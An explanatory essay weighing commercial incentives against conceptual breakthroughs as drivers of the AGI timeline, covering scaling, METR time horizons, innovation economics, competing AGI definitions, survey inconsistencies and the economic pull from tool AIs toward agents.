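# Whether commercial incentives or conceptual breakthroughs do more to set the date of artificial general intelligence

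## What is the disagreement about?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people can, though writers differ on how capable it must be. Forecasters call a prediction of when it will arrive a timeline, and usually give a probability for each year. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, shows that timelines vary widely. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median forecast was a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047. Some heads of AI companies expect AGI within one to four years.

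Different definitions explain part of this gap. But people with similar training, working in the same organisation with the same data, also reach very different dates, and much of that disagreement is about what is holding AGI back. Some forecasters think the main ideas already exist and that companies seeking profit will combine them. Others think at least one idea is missing and that nobody can schedule its discovery.

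### The vocabulary

Most of today's leading AI systems are large language models (LLMs). These are neural networks that learn to predict text from an enormous amount of writing, and companies then train them further to be useful. An LLM becomes an agent when it takes many actions in pursuit of a goal, such as running code or using websites.

Compute is the computing power that developers use to train or run AI. Scaling means improving AI with more compute and data while keeping broadly the same methods. As compute increases, a language model's error in predicting text falls with surprising regularity, roughly in proportion to C^−α, where C is compute and α is a small constant. If α is 0.05, each doubling of compute cuts the error by about 3.4%. The formula doesn't predict which abilities appear at which level of error, and much of the argument about AGI is over which abilities further reductions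 in error would bring.

Algorithmic progress means better methods that reach the same performance with less compute. Forecasters often multiply this progress by the growth in computing power and call the result effective compute. Suppose a company uses ten times as much computing power, and its researchers find a method that needs only a third as much for the same result. Effective compute has risen thirtyfold. A conceptual breakthrough is an idea about how to build or train AI that more spending on known methods would not have replaced. The company's new method doesn't qualify, because tripling the computing budget would have achieved the same result. In practice the distinction is hard to apply, because nobody can test what known methods would achieve with an unlimited budget.

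Test scores are a poor guide to what a model could do in a job. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) timed skilled people on a set of tasks and gave the same tasks to AI models. They proposed measuring a model by its time horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time. METR (2026), the nonprofit behind the measure, estimated that time horizons doubled around every seven months from 2019 to 2025. Sarma and colleagues note signs that growth has since sped up. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) added far longer and more open-ended tasks in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* and found some abilities still improving exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

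The trend in METR's time horizons is more robust than any single horizon estimate. In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reworked the data to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. This changed the doubling time by less than 10%, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

### Two positions and one in between

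The case for commercial incentives is that a machine that does skilled work would be worth a fortune, and a firm that lets a rival build it first may not survive. Firms therefore pay to develop whatever abilities customers find lacking. On this view, combining reasoning, decision-making, action and self-improvement in one system is a hard engineering problem rather than a conceptual one, and the date depends mostly on how fast firms can build data centres and hire people. Sarma and colleagues treat the spending as an implicit forecast. The large technology companies planned to put more than $300 billion into AI infrastructure in 2025, whereas Cyc, the most ambitious single project of the 1980s AI boom, received about $500 million over a decade. They also warn, it seems rightly, that the spending does not independently confirm the forecast, because the firms that spend most also make the boldest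 predictions.

People who stress conceptual breakthroughs reply that money buys more of what engineers already know how to make. If today's methods lack something essential (lasting learning from experience and an internal model of how the world works are two candidates), then a larger budget yields a better LLM that still lacks it. The date then depends on a discovery, which cannot be scheduled. In the strongest version that Sarma and colleagues describe, current systems also cannot invent the designs that would replace them, so AGI has to wait for human insight. François Chollet, a co-founder of the ARC Prize, even holds that the rush to LLMs set AGI back by five to ten years, according to Afifi-Sabet (2026), in *Quote of the day by ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet*.

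Many researchers think AGI needs both commercial investment and conceptual breakthroughs, and ask which is scarcer. They can't know whether an idea about training works until someone tests it, which is often very expensive, and a vast data centre is of limited use to researchers with nothing new to try. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) describes this as a loop in which more capable AI supplies more research labour, which adds to total research effort and so produces more capable AI. The loop weakens if labour grows while the compute for experiments stays fixed.

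Davidson's evidence is an estimate in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026), Lifland, Halstead and colleagues at the AI Futures Project report that METR thinks Anthropic now makes progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, with anything from 1.3 to 3 times plausible, and that AI causes perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Davidson infers that a shortage of compute does not limit progress as early as some economists have argued, though it may do so later. Outsiders cannot check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. But if Davidson is right, the scarce input can change from one year to the next, and the question of whether money or ideas matter more may have no single answer even for one company.

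### Three meanings of "main driver"

Some of the disagreement is verbal, because people mean different things by the main driver of AGI's arrival date. They may mean the input whose absence would delay AGI most, or the input that explains most past progress. Forecasters often mean the input whose uncertainty makes their dates differ. An indispensable input causes no disagreement if everyone expects the same amount of it.

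An example with invented numbers shows how forecasters can agree about compute and still disagree about the date of AGI. Suppose AGI needs a certain amount of compute and one new idea, and arrives as soon as both are available. Suppose also that companies have already signed the contracts for the compute, so every forecaster expects it in 2031. Nobody knows when the idea will arrive; half the forecasters say 2028 and half say 2045. Their dates for AGI are therefore 2031 and 2045, and the whole 14-year difference comes from their disagreement about when the idea will arrive.

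If the contracts were cancelled and the compute arrived only in 2060, AGI would slip to 2060 for everyone, a delay of 29 years for the optimists and 15 for the pessimists. If the contracts stayed in place but half the research groups closed, delaying the idea by ten years, AGI would slip to 2038 for the optimists and 2055 for the pessimists, a delay of seven and ten years. In this example, spending is the main driver of delay, while the idea is the main reason forecasters disagree. Neither comparison shows which input did more in the past decade.

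The question about delay only makes sense if we specify how much each input is cut, because AGI in the example never arrives if either is removed entirely. The answer can reverse depending on the sizes of the cuts.

Forecasters who agree on both budgets and methods can also disagree about how much ability a given amount of effective compute produces. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) describe how they used time horizons to estimate the effective compute that would automate coding at an AI company. People disagree strongly about whether horizons should grow faster than exponentially as effective compute rises, and this can lead to "vastly different predictions".

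### Demand-pull and technology-push

Economists have argued over a more general form of the question since at least the 1960s. The "demand-pull" thesis is that demand leads to inventions because inventors work on what people will pay for. The "technology-push" thesis is that science and engineering make inventions possible, and markets then form around them.

Schmookler (1962), in *Changes in Industry and in the State of Knowledge*, supplied the classic evidence for demand-pull. He plotted American railroad patents over about a century against railroad investment and share prices, his stand-in for expected profit. The three curves rose and fell together. Share prices reached their all-time high in 1908, investment in 1911 and patents in 1912. Schmookler thought the inventions had not set off the investment, since patents usually reached their peaks and troughs one to three years after investment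 did. Even allowing for delays at the patent office, the two at best moved together. He also found no evidence that scientific discoveries had triggered the important inventions in railroading, farming, paper making or oil refining, though he granted that chemistry had sometimes made them possible.

He also asked a question that people who believe in technology-push still have to answer. If existing knowledge explains new inventions, why do some follow at once while others take decades, and why do only some of the possible ones ever appear? His own answer was mainly that invention depends on expected costs and benefits. He acknowledged that the railroads were a problem for his view too, because their long decline after about 1910 came from rival inventions, cars and lorries.

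Later work found a weaker link between demand and invention. Schmookler had compared industries and found that investment accounted for 85% to 92% of the variation in patents on capital goods. Scherer (1982), in *Demand-Pull and Technological Invention*, repeated the test with patents from 443 large American companies and a much fuller list of industries, and found that investment accounted for 54%. For industrial materials, the comparable figure was 15% to 20%. Demand mattered, but so did differences in what each industry's science had made possible.

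Mowery and Rosenberg (1979), in *The influence of market demand upon innovation*, criticized the demand-pull literature for defining demand so broadly that almost any influence could count. Chidamber and Kon (1993), in *A Research Retrospective of Innovation Inception and Success*, describe a survey that illustrates the problem. Market factors came first in 45% of the innovations and manufacturing factors in 30%, and the researchers added the two together to conclude that three-quarters were responses to demand. Mowery and Rosenberg wanted evidence that the demand curve had shifted, meaning that buyers had become willing to buy more at a given price, and not just that people wanted something. The distinction applies fairly well to AGI, since people wanted machines to do their work long before LLMs existed, and that desire was not enough to produce them. Mowery and Rosenberg held that demand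 and supply were both crucial.

Chidamber and Kon compared eight of the main studies and traced much of the conflict to different definitions, questions and levels of analysis. Studies of single firms or projects tended to favour demand. A researcher who followed high-fructose corn syrup through forty years of records found that it originated in medical research on cell metabolism that was not intended to produce a sweetener. *Demand-pull, technology-push, and the direction of technological change* (Hötte, 2021) examined 307 American manufacturing industries from 1977 to 2012 and found support for technology-push but none for demand-pull as a driver of growth and innovation.

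This evidence applies only partly to AGI. Patent counts average over thousands of mostly small inventions, so their correlation with investment is good evidence that money affects how much people invent and in which field, but weak evidence about when one particular discovery will be made, which is what an AGI timeline has to estimate.

### RAND's three groups of forecasters

Sarma and colleagues sort today's forecasters into three groups. One group, the scaling maximalists, expects current designs to reach AGI in the late 2020s or early 2030s, given more compute and AI's help with research. They see better algorithms as useful but incidental. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, is the leading example. In January 2026 he predicted that models would match Nobel laureates in several fields within one to two years.

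Paradigm shift advocates think that deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks, is a sound foundation but that AGI needs significant work beyond scaling. Those who think a few targeted innovations will be enough expect AGI between the mid-2030s and the 2040s, while those who think it needs a radical departure expect it in the 2050s or later. Doubting LLMs does not always mean expecting a late date, however. The computer scientist Yann LeCun argues that today's kind of LLM cannot reach human-level intelligence, but in 2024 he said that human-level AI would take "several years if not a decade", with a chance of much longer.

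Economic skeptics mostly doubt that AGI would transform the economy quickly, because regulation, robotics and the reorganisation of firms all take time. They may still accept that AGI-level ability will come soon. After American factories first adopted electricity, productivity gains across whole sectors took two to four decades to appear. The skeptics' date of the 2040s or later therefore refers to economic transformation. A computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 could both be right. Slow adoption would affect when AGI arrives only indirectly, for instance if disappointing sales led firms to cut their research.

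These are ideal types from a review of other people's forecasts, and nobody has counted how many forecasters belong to each. They also fit the dispute over money and ideas only loosely. A government could pay for scaling without seeking profit, and a paradigm shift advocate could believe that profit-seeking firms will fund the research and soon make the missing discovery.

VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) reports that AI systems helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a 167-year-old problem about prime numbers, in November 2026, and that a computer has checked the proof. According to Newsroom America, models have gained most in mathematics and coding, where a computer can check the answer, and remain weaker at work that calls for judgement. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff judged none of the results useful.

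## Which abilities must a general AI have, and how does the answer move the date?

AI models remain weaker at work that calls for judgement than at mathematics and coding. How much that weakness affects a forecast of AGI's date depends on how the forecaster defines AGI. People who define it by paid work tend to treat weak judgement as a fault that firms must fix before customers entrust more work to AI, while those who define it by the ability to learn as humans do may see it as a sign that something basic is missing. The choice of definition can move a forecast by decades. In the best-known survey of AI researchers, even a change of wording that should hardly have mattered moved the median forecast by 69 years.

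### Work-based definitions

One definition of AGI specifies no abilities. OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft reportedly treats AGI as AI that can create $100 billion in profits, according to the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, citing a December 2024 TechCrunch article. Profit is an odd measure of intelligence, because a narrow product could pass the threshold if enough people bought it, while a machine that could do any job might fail if rivals sold the same thing at cost. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, puts the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at $100 billion by July 2026, but the threshold is for profit, not revenue.

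OpenAI's charter sets a more familiar standard, which is the ability to do most economically valuable work. Sarma and colleagues use a similar standard, requiring a system to do most such work at or above human level across a wide range of domains. "Most" could mean most tasks, most hours or most wages. The value of work also changes once machines can do it. If AI made bookkeeping almost free, bookkeeping would shrink as a share of what people pay for, and the share of work that machines still couldn't do would grow. A system could therefore automate one trade after another and still fall short of "most" for a long time.

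Vague definitions also suit people who are raising money. The AI Now Institute argues that companies keep attracting investment by asserting that AGI is always on the horizon. If that is right, commercial incentives can change the announced date of AGI without advancing the technology.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) uses a much tighter definition. The institute runs a panel of AI experts and superforecasters (people with an unusually good record of predicting events). It defines AGI for this panel as a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system is measured against human performance in 2025 and may cost at most five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour.

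*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025), a survey of 2,778 researchers in October 2023, sets a higher bar with two definitions. High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) arrives when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Full automation of labour arrives when, for any occupation, people could build machines that do it better and more cheaply than human workers. Both include physical work, so the machines must be able to drive trucks and perform surgery. Grace and colleagues told respondents to ignore cases such as jury service, where being human is an advantage.

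Requiring a machine to do every task is a much stricter test than requiring 90% of them. Suppose a job consists of 20 tasks, and each has a 95% chance, independently of the others, of being one a machine can do by some year. The machine then has about a 92% chance of being able to do at least 18 of them, but only about a 36% chance of being able to do all 20. Real tasks are not independent, so the gap is probably smaller, but the date for a machine that can do every task still depends on when it can do the hardest one.

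### Learning-based definitions

Other writers care less about which jobs a system can do than about how it comes to do them. *What General Intelligence Requires* (Bakshi, 2026) builds on two earlier definitions. In 2007 Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed scoring an agent by its performance in every environment a computer could generate, with simpler environments counting for more. The score is the sum over all environments of 2^−K × V, where K is the length of the shortest program that generates the environment and V is the agent's expected reward there. Nobody can compute K in general, so the formula can't help date AGI. In 2019 Chollet argued for measuring how efficiently a system learns new skills from little experience. On that view, a program that reaches grandmaster level after ten million games of chess has shown less intelligence than a child who plays decently after fifty.

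Some alignment researchers instead require mental capacities: reasoning, reflecting on one's own thinking, choosing and pursuing subgoals autonomously, and several kinds of lasting learning. A system that lacked only the learning would not qualify, however much work it did.

Bakshi, a lawyer at a New Delhi firm, has the longest list, with 23 requirements in eight clusters, chosen from 30 candidates. General intelligence here means the capacity to acquire and use competence in any domain, given enough time and information. Each requirement had to be necessary for any general intelligence, independent of the rest, specific to its own level of description, and supported by at least two research traditions. One requirement is symbol grounding, the connection between a system's internal symbols and the things they stand for. AI researchers ask whether a model's symbols connect to anything except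 other symbols, and anthropologists observe that people form concepts by handling things. Lawyers would add that someone cannot serve as a witness if their words have no connection to the shared world.

Bakshi concludes from this that neither a single advance nor scaling alone can produce AGI, because progress at one level of description is not progress at another. The argument extends the philosopher Jerry Fodor's view that the categories of one science often can't be translated into those of a more basic science. Fodor's view seems sound, but I don't think Bakshi's conclusion follows from it.

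Biologists cannot define "eye" in terms of physics, since insects and mammals see with very different organs, yet natural selection alone produced eyes, ears, wings and brains. One training process might likewise produce several abilities that have no common description. Bakshi states five predictions that could prove the framework wrong, and accepts that designs already under development may meet some of the requirements, but fully examines only six of the 23 requirements.

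| Definition | What the system must do | Physical work? | Must it learn new things by itself? | Date attached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI–Microsoft agreement, as reported | Create $100 billion in profits | No | No | None |
| OpenAI's charter, and Sarma and colleagues | Most economically valuable work, at human level or above | Only as part of "most" | Only if the work needs it | None |
| Forecasting Research Institute | Outperform a 90th-percentile professional on 90% of non-physical tasks, at up to five times the cost | No | Only if the work needs it | 2050 (median expert, if it happens before 2100) |
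| HLMI, in Grace and colleagues | Every task, better and more cheaply than people | Yes | Only if the work needs it | 2047 (50% chance) |
| Full automation of labour, in Grace and colleagues | Every occupation, better and more cheaply than people | Yes | Only if the work needs it | 2116 (50% chance) |
| Lists of mental capacities | Reason, reflect, act autonomously and learn | No | Yes | None |
| Chollet's 2019 definition | Acquire new skills efficiently from little experience | No | Yes | None |
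| Bakshi | Acquire and use competence in any domain, which takes 23 properties | Perhaps, through symbol grounding | Yes | None |

Every date in the table is for AGI under a work-based definition. People who think AGI must learn as humans do also give dates, but those are for a different event, so they aren't directly comparable with the survey medians.

### What AI systems could do by late 2026

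AI systems now plainly have broad knowledge, fluent language and the ability to reason about problems with checkable answers. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, Todd records a rise from 40% at the end of 2025 to 94% by September 2026. AI systems can also write code. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) reports that, as of November 2026, Anthropic's model Claude wrote more than 90% of the code that the company merged into its codebase.

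Current models can do some parts of AI research. The same paper concludes from public evidence that leading companies are close to handing over the execution of research entirely. Models write most of the research code, generate and filter training data, and supply the reward signal in later training. On a scale of automation from level 0 (no AI) to level 5 (full autonomy), Anthropic estimates that more than 90% of its work is at level 3 ("AI collaborates") or above. OpenAI's research organisation uses 5.7 workdays of AI agent effort for every workday of human labour. These figures measure effort and authorship, not how much of the judgement about what to try came from machines. METR's assessment of the tests that models designed suggests that models still rarely show such judgement.

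*Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) tests models on ordinary office work, using more than 6,000 text-based tasks from the US Department of Labor's catalogue of occupations and over 60,000 evaluations from experienced workers. In the second quarter of 2024, models succeeded at roughly 60% of tasks that take a person about an hour and a half. By the third quarter of 2025, the figure was above 70%. If the trend holds, models will complete most text-based tasks with 88% to 97% success by 2030. Success here means minimally sufficient quality, which is far below the Forecasting Research Institute's standard of beating nine professionals out of ten.

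Mertens and colleagues also found that abilities improved broadly and continuously, with little sign of sudden jumps on narrow sets of tasks. This is some evidence against the breakthrough view, because if current systems lacked an ability that much ordinary work depends on, the tasks that need it would probably have stalled while others improved. But the sample contained only text-based tasks that an LLM could address, so it probably excluded the tasks most likely to stall.

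Systems can also act alone on long tasks, but how long depends heavily on the success rate required. METR's usual time horizon is the length of task a model completes half the time. At an 80% success rate, a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model reached a horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes in May 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel when a model would reach eight hours at that rate. The median expert gave an even chance by 2030, and the median superforecaster by 2028. Even 80% is low for a job, where it would mean failing at one day's work in five.

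Social reasoning is harder to assess. Bakshi describes tests of theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people believe and intend. In one set, GPT-4 matched or beat people on most tasks and fell behind only in spotting a faux pas. In another, it outdid adults on sixth-order inferences, such as "she thinks that he believes that they want…". Other researchers found that performance dropped substantially when they reworded the questions awkwardly. The models tested are now several generations old, so these results don't show whether newer ones have the same weakness.

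People still disagree about whether a general AI needs the ability to keep learning on the job, an internal model of how the world works, or symbol grounding. Some researchers think that continual learning needs a new idea. The dispute is partly about what counts as learning, such as whether a model that saves notes and reads them later has learned anything. Scales with several levels avoid some of these disputes. One that Bakshi cites grades systems by depth and breadth of ability. In 2024 its designers placed the leading LLMs at "Emerging AGI", and no deployed system had reached the next level, "Competent AGI".

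### Two survey questions, 69 years apart

Grace and colleagues report a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2047 and of full automation of labour by 2116. The dates were 2060 and 2164 in the 2022 survey, and 2061 and 2136 in the 2016 survey. The HLMI date therefore moved one year earlier between 2016 and 2022, and another thirteen years earlier by 2023.

Logically the two dates should be close together, and if anything in the opposite order. If machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, they can do every task in a surgeon's job, and the same goes for every other job. HLMI therefore implies full automation, or something very near it. Full automation need not imply HLMI, because some tasks may belong to no occupation. For any year t, then,

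P(full automation by t) ≥ P(HLMI by t)

and full automation should have the earlier median. One might object that a job is more than its tasks, since somebody has to decide what to do next and settle conflicts between one duty and another. But those are tasks too, and it is hard to find 69 years in whatever is left over.

*How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) finds the gap in respondents' raw answers, so the statistical analysis did not create it. Half the respondents gave the number of years until they would put the chance of the event at 10%, 50% and 90%, while the other half gave the chance of the event within periods that the survey specified.

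| Median answer | Every task (HLMI) | Every occupation (full automation) |
|---|---|---|
| Years until a 10% chance | 5 | 40 |
| Years until a 50% chance | 20 | 70 |
| Years until a 90% chance | 50 | 100 |
| Chance within 10 years | 10% | 0% |
| Chance within 20 years | 30% | 2% |
| Chance within 40 years (tasks) or 50 years (occupations) | 50% | 10% |

Grace and colleagues write that they do not know what causes the gap, but they point to two differences in the questionnaire. Only the HLMI question told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption. And before people answered about full automation, they gave dates for four occupations (truck driver, surgeon, retail salesperson and AI researcher) and named a job that they thought would be among the last to be automated. The second difference looks more important, because someone who has just thought about one of the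 hardest jobs to automate will probably give a later date than someone who reads "every task" and pictures a typical one.

Sarma and colleagues offer a simpler explanation, that full automation requires economic deployment as well as capability. This conflicts with the survey's wording, because both definitions include the instruction "Think feasibility, not adoption." Some respondents may have thought about adoption anyway, which would explain the gap because adoption lags far behind ability. Todd reports that AI assisted with 5.7% of work tasks at the end of 2025, when models could already complete most of the text-based tasks that Mertens and colleagues tested.

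Another answer in the survey suggests that few respondents had thought through the decades between the two dates. Grace and colleagues asked how likely it was that AI would be vastly better than people at all professions thirty years after HLMI, and the median answer was 60%. If HLMI came in 2047, that would be 2077, almost four decades before 2116, the median date for machines that are merely better than people at every occupation. The comparison is loose, because the 2116 figure also allows for HLMI coming late. Still, the blogger thezvi, in *AI Impacts Survey*, had reason to ask whether respondents really expected machines to do AI research better and more cheaply than people for two generations while the world stayed normal. He guessed that they had chosen not to think about it too hard.

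Each respondent may have been consistent. The HLMI question had 1,714 respondents and the one about full automation had 774, and Grace and colleagues often gave different versions of a question to different random groups. But random groups of this size should agree on average, so the inconsistency comes from how people answer such questions.

The form of the answer also affects the forecast. Respondents who named a year for each probability put an even chance of HLMI 17 years away, while those who gave a probability for each year put it 34 years away. The combined figure of 24 years, which yields 2047, is a compromise between the two. The raw medians in the table show the same effect: the median date for an even chance of HLMI was 20 years away, but the median probability of HLMI within 20 years was 30%. Perhaps a question that mentions 40 years makes that seem a reasonable time to wait.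 As a third method, Grace and colleagues asked respondents how much of the way to human-level performance their field had come during their careers, and extrapolated from the answers to get 19 years.

Respondents also disagree more than a single median shows. Adamczewski found that their probabilities of full automation by 2080 and by 2100 form two clusters, one near zero and one near certainty. Grace and colleagues average everyone's probability for each year and report the year in which the average reaches 50%. With two clusters, that happens roughly when the confident group becomes as large as the doubtful one, so the reported year can be one that hardly any respondent considers likely. Under the same method, the average does not reach 80% until 2843.

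Adamczewski prefers to merge the two questions and take the median respondent, which gives a 20% chance by 2048, a 50% chance by 2073 and an 80% chance by 2103. He has only moderate confidence in the merger and very little in choosing the median over the mean. Merging contradictory answers doesn't reconcile them, so 2073 is no more authoritative than 2047. His advice to publish the spread is more useful. The middle half of respondents put the chance by 2048 anywhere from 1% to 60%. He also found that the HLMI result has received far more coverage than the full automation result, which is why 2047 has become the date that "AI researchers expect".

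AI Impacts' *FAQ* lists another round of the survey in 2024, and the group published the results in September 2026. Todd reports that more than 1,000 researchers took part, and that their median date for AI solving a mathematics problem as hard as the Millennium Prize problems was about 2054. He adds that AI seems to have solved one of those problems, on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow, in September 2026, less than two years after the survey. AI helped prove another, the Riemann hypothesis, that November. This is only one survey question, but respondents presumably relied on the same sense of what is hard for machines when they dated everything else.

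These medians don't show whether respondents expect AGI to come from spending or from ideas. In another survey, cited by the AI Now Institute, the Association for the Advancement of AI questioned nearly 500 researchers, and 76% thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to yield AGI. A researcher could hold that view and still answer 2047 by assuming that someone will find the missing ideas by then. That survey dates from March 2025, before most of the progress described above.

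### Panels, prediction sites and company heads

In April and May 2026, the median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel gave an 80% chance that most panellists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the experts' median date is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065, while superforecasters gave 2047. Because these dates are conditional, someone who held all the experts' median views would put the chance of AGI by 2050 at 40% (0.8 × 0.5). Their estimate would reach 50% in about 2057, since that requires a conditional probability of 62.5%, midway between the figures for 2050 and 2065.

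As defined, this AGI should be much easier to build than HLMI, because it does no physical work, may fail at one task in ten and may cost five times as much as a person. Yet the panel's experts gave a later date for it than the survey's respondents, asked three years earlier, gave for HLMI. Some of the gap may come from the requirement that a majority of panellists agree, since experts could argue for years about a system that already met the definition. The rest must come from differences between the people asked or between the questions they answered, but how much each contributes is unknown.

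Metaculus, a website where people submit and update forecasts, has questions that define "weak" and "strong" AGI by the tests a system must pass. Sarma and colleagues report that estimates for thresholds of this kind fell from 50 years away to five, counting from 2025, even where the tests include robotics. Everyone can tell when a system has passed a fixed test, but developers can train for it, so a system might pass in 2030 and still fall well short of HLMI.

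Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said in March 2025 that AI would match humans at any task in five to ten years, according to a CNBC headline that the AI Now Institute cites. His milestone is close to HLMI but easier to reach, because HLMI requires machines to beat people on both quality and price. His range ends twelve years before the survey's median. Lifland and colleagues choose a much narrower milestone, an AI that a company would rather rely on than the best human researchers, and expect it in 2027.

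### How the definition tilts the argument

A work-based definition suits the incentive view because every missing ability has a buyer. If a model drafts contracts well but reconciles accounts badly, accountancy firms will pay for the improvement. A developer can hire accountants to write examples, build practice exercises from them and sell the result. Once this has been done enough times in enough trades, the system meets the charter's standard without ever having learned a trade on its own. The date then depends mostly on how quickly firms can work through the missing abilities, and money speeds that up.

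Under Chollet's definition, none of that counts as progress towards AGI, which requires a method that learns from fewer examples. A developer who doubled the budget and covered twice as many trades would be no closer if each new trade still took as many examples as the last. Anyone who doubts that current methods can be made to learn efficiently enough will expect AGI to require a discovery, and will see sales as weak evidence that it is near.

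The two kinds of definition overlap because learning is a large part of many jobs. A new lawyer spends months finding out how particular clients, partners and judges behave, and nobody could write all of it down for a training set. If more than a tenth of professional tasks depend on such knowledge, a system must learn on the job to meet the Forecasting Research Institute's definition too. Firms would then have a strong incentive to fund research into how to build such a system, but the date would still depend on somebody finding the missing idea.

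It is also unclear whose learning should count. When a developer retrains a model for a new trade, the company and the model together have learned something, even if the model alone could not. That distinction was clear while people did the retraining, but it becomes less clear as models write the code, filter the data and supply the reward signals, as *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* describes. A model that could cheaply retrain itself from start to finish whenever it met something new might satisfy a customer who wanted continual learning, even if it used far more examples than a person would and so did badly by Chollet's measure.

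The same ambiguity may explain some of the survey's 69-year gap. "Task" suggests something a firm could train a model to do, while "occupation" suggests a person who copes with whatever comes up. If respondents read the words that way, those asked about tasks were forecasting engineering, and those asked about occupations were forecasting human-like learning. A future survey could test this by asking half its respondents about a machine that can do every job after its makers have trained it for each one, and the other half about a machine that learns each job by itself.

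## How could market pressure turn today's models into a general system?

People who expect commercial incentives to produce AGI usually argue that every stage on the way earns money, so firms that sell ordinary products could end up building a general system without planning to or particularly wanting to.

The argument is that customers will pay more for finished work than for advice, so developers can make money by adding the abilities that finished work requires. If a model only explains how to reconcile a set of accounts, an accountancy firm still has to pay someone to do it. A model that reconciles the accounts itself saves the firm most of that person's time, and the developer can charge for that saving. Unlike giving advice, doing the work requires the model to plan the job, remember what it has already done, operate the accounting software, and notice and correct its own mistakes.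 Wherever it falls short, a person has to step in, and the customer will pay extra for a version that doesn't need that person.

Profit favors generality because the same abilities are useful in many trades. A developer that improves planning for accountants can sell the improvement to lawyers and engineers too. Training a leading model costs a great deal and copying it costs almost nothing, so developers have good reason to use one model for as many kinds of work as they can. AI companies also gain a lot from using AI that improves AI, because their own programmers and researchers are very expensive. METR estimates that such AI already causes most of the recent acceleration at Anthropic.

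### Why tools tend to become agents

The pseudonymous essayist Gwern made an early version of the argument in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, mostly written before GPT-3 appeared in 2020. Gwern was answering people, including Holden Karnofsky, who hoped that developers could keep AI safe by building only tools. In Karnofsky's description, both tools and agents calculate which action would best serve some aim, but a tool then describes that action to a person, whereas an agent carries it out. Google Maps is a tool in this sense because it suggests a route and leaves the driving to a person.

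Gwern's economic argument is that the person becomes the bottleneck. It relies on Amdahl's law, a rule from computing about what happens when only part of a process gets faster. If a machine takes over a share p of the work and does it s times as fast, the whole job speeds up by a factor of

1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

However fast an AI system becomes, it can't speed up a whole job by a factor of more than 1/(1 − p), where p is the share of the original working time that it takes over. Suppose a job used to take a person ten hours, and an AI system now does nine hours' worth of it, leaving a person one hour of checking. If the system works ten times as fast as the person did, the job takes 1.9 hours. If it works a hundred times as fast, the job still takes about 1.1 hours, but without the check it would take just over five minutes. As AI gets faster, customers gain more by removing the person,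 and at some point they may accept a few more mistakes to do so.

Gwern's best historical example is "advanced chess", in which people play with a computer's help. At first grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the computer to catch blunders. Later, players who weren't grandmasters left most of the play to the computer and picked among its suggestions. From about 2007, human mistakes increasingly decided games, some as trivial as a misplaced click, and people now mostly just prepare the openings. But chess has a fixed aim and an undisputed winner, and in most jobs it takes far longer to find out whether the human check was worth keeping.

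Gwern also argues that agents will be more intelligent than tools, partly as a matter of definition. An agent can behave as a tool by only answering questions, so the best possible agent must be at least as good as the best possible tool. As Gwern acknowledges, this assumes the agent has enough data to learn when acting is pointless. The argument also doesn't show which of the two a given training budget would produce first.

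A more practical argument is that a system able to choose actions can also choose which examples to learn from, how long to think about a question, and when to look something up or run a program. Gwern compares this to statistical experiments, where choosing measurements well can be at least 50% more efficient than dividing them evenly.

If Anyone Builds It, a site that campaigns for AI companies to stop, also states in *Aren't AIs just tools?* that the companies are trying to make AI agentic because users want it and it makes business sense. But Gwern allowed that regulation and the fear of rare disasters could slow the change, or even stop it in some fields.

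### Adding what language models lacked

In the spring of 2023, some alignment researchers proposed a way to turn an LLM into the kind of agent customers want. They compared an LLM to a person with excellent automatic command of language but no memory of particular events, no goals, and no executive function (the ability to direct one's own thinking). They expected programmers to supply most of what was missing with fairly simple software wrapped around the model.

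AutoGPT, which enthusiasts were already running, showed how a script could direct a model toward a goal. The user typed in the goal, and the script prompted the model to divide it into subgoals and choose an action for the first one, such as a web search. The script then called the model again to judge whether the action had worked, and either tried again or moved on. For memory, the program stored text from earlier steps, searched it for passages that resembled the current situation, and added them to the prompt.

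The researchers expected fast progress partly because such experiments were cheap. Nobody had to train a new model, so individuals and small firms could join in. They also expected that anything that worked would sell, and that the additions would be much more useful together than alone. If an agent fails to order a hairbrush from an online shop, for example, executive function lets it work out which step went wrong, and memory then lets it recall how it handled a similar step on another site.

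Predictions about what agents would be able to do were largely right. As of late 2026, agents plan, use software, keep notes and check their own work, and customers pay for the results. But AutoGPT itself accomplished little because it often got stuck in loops or strayed from the task, and fixing this took more than better scripts.

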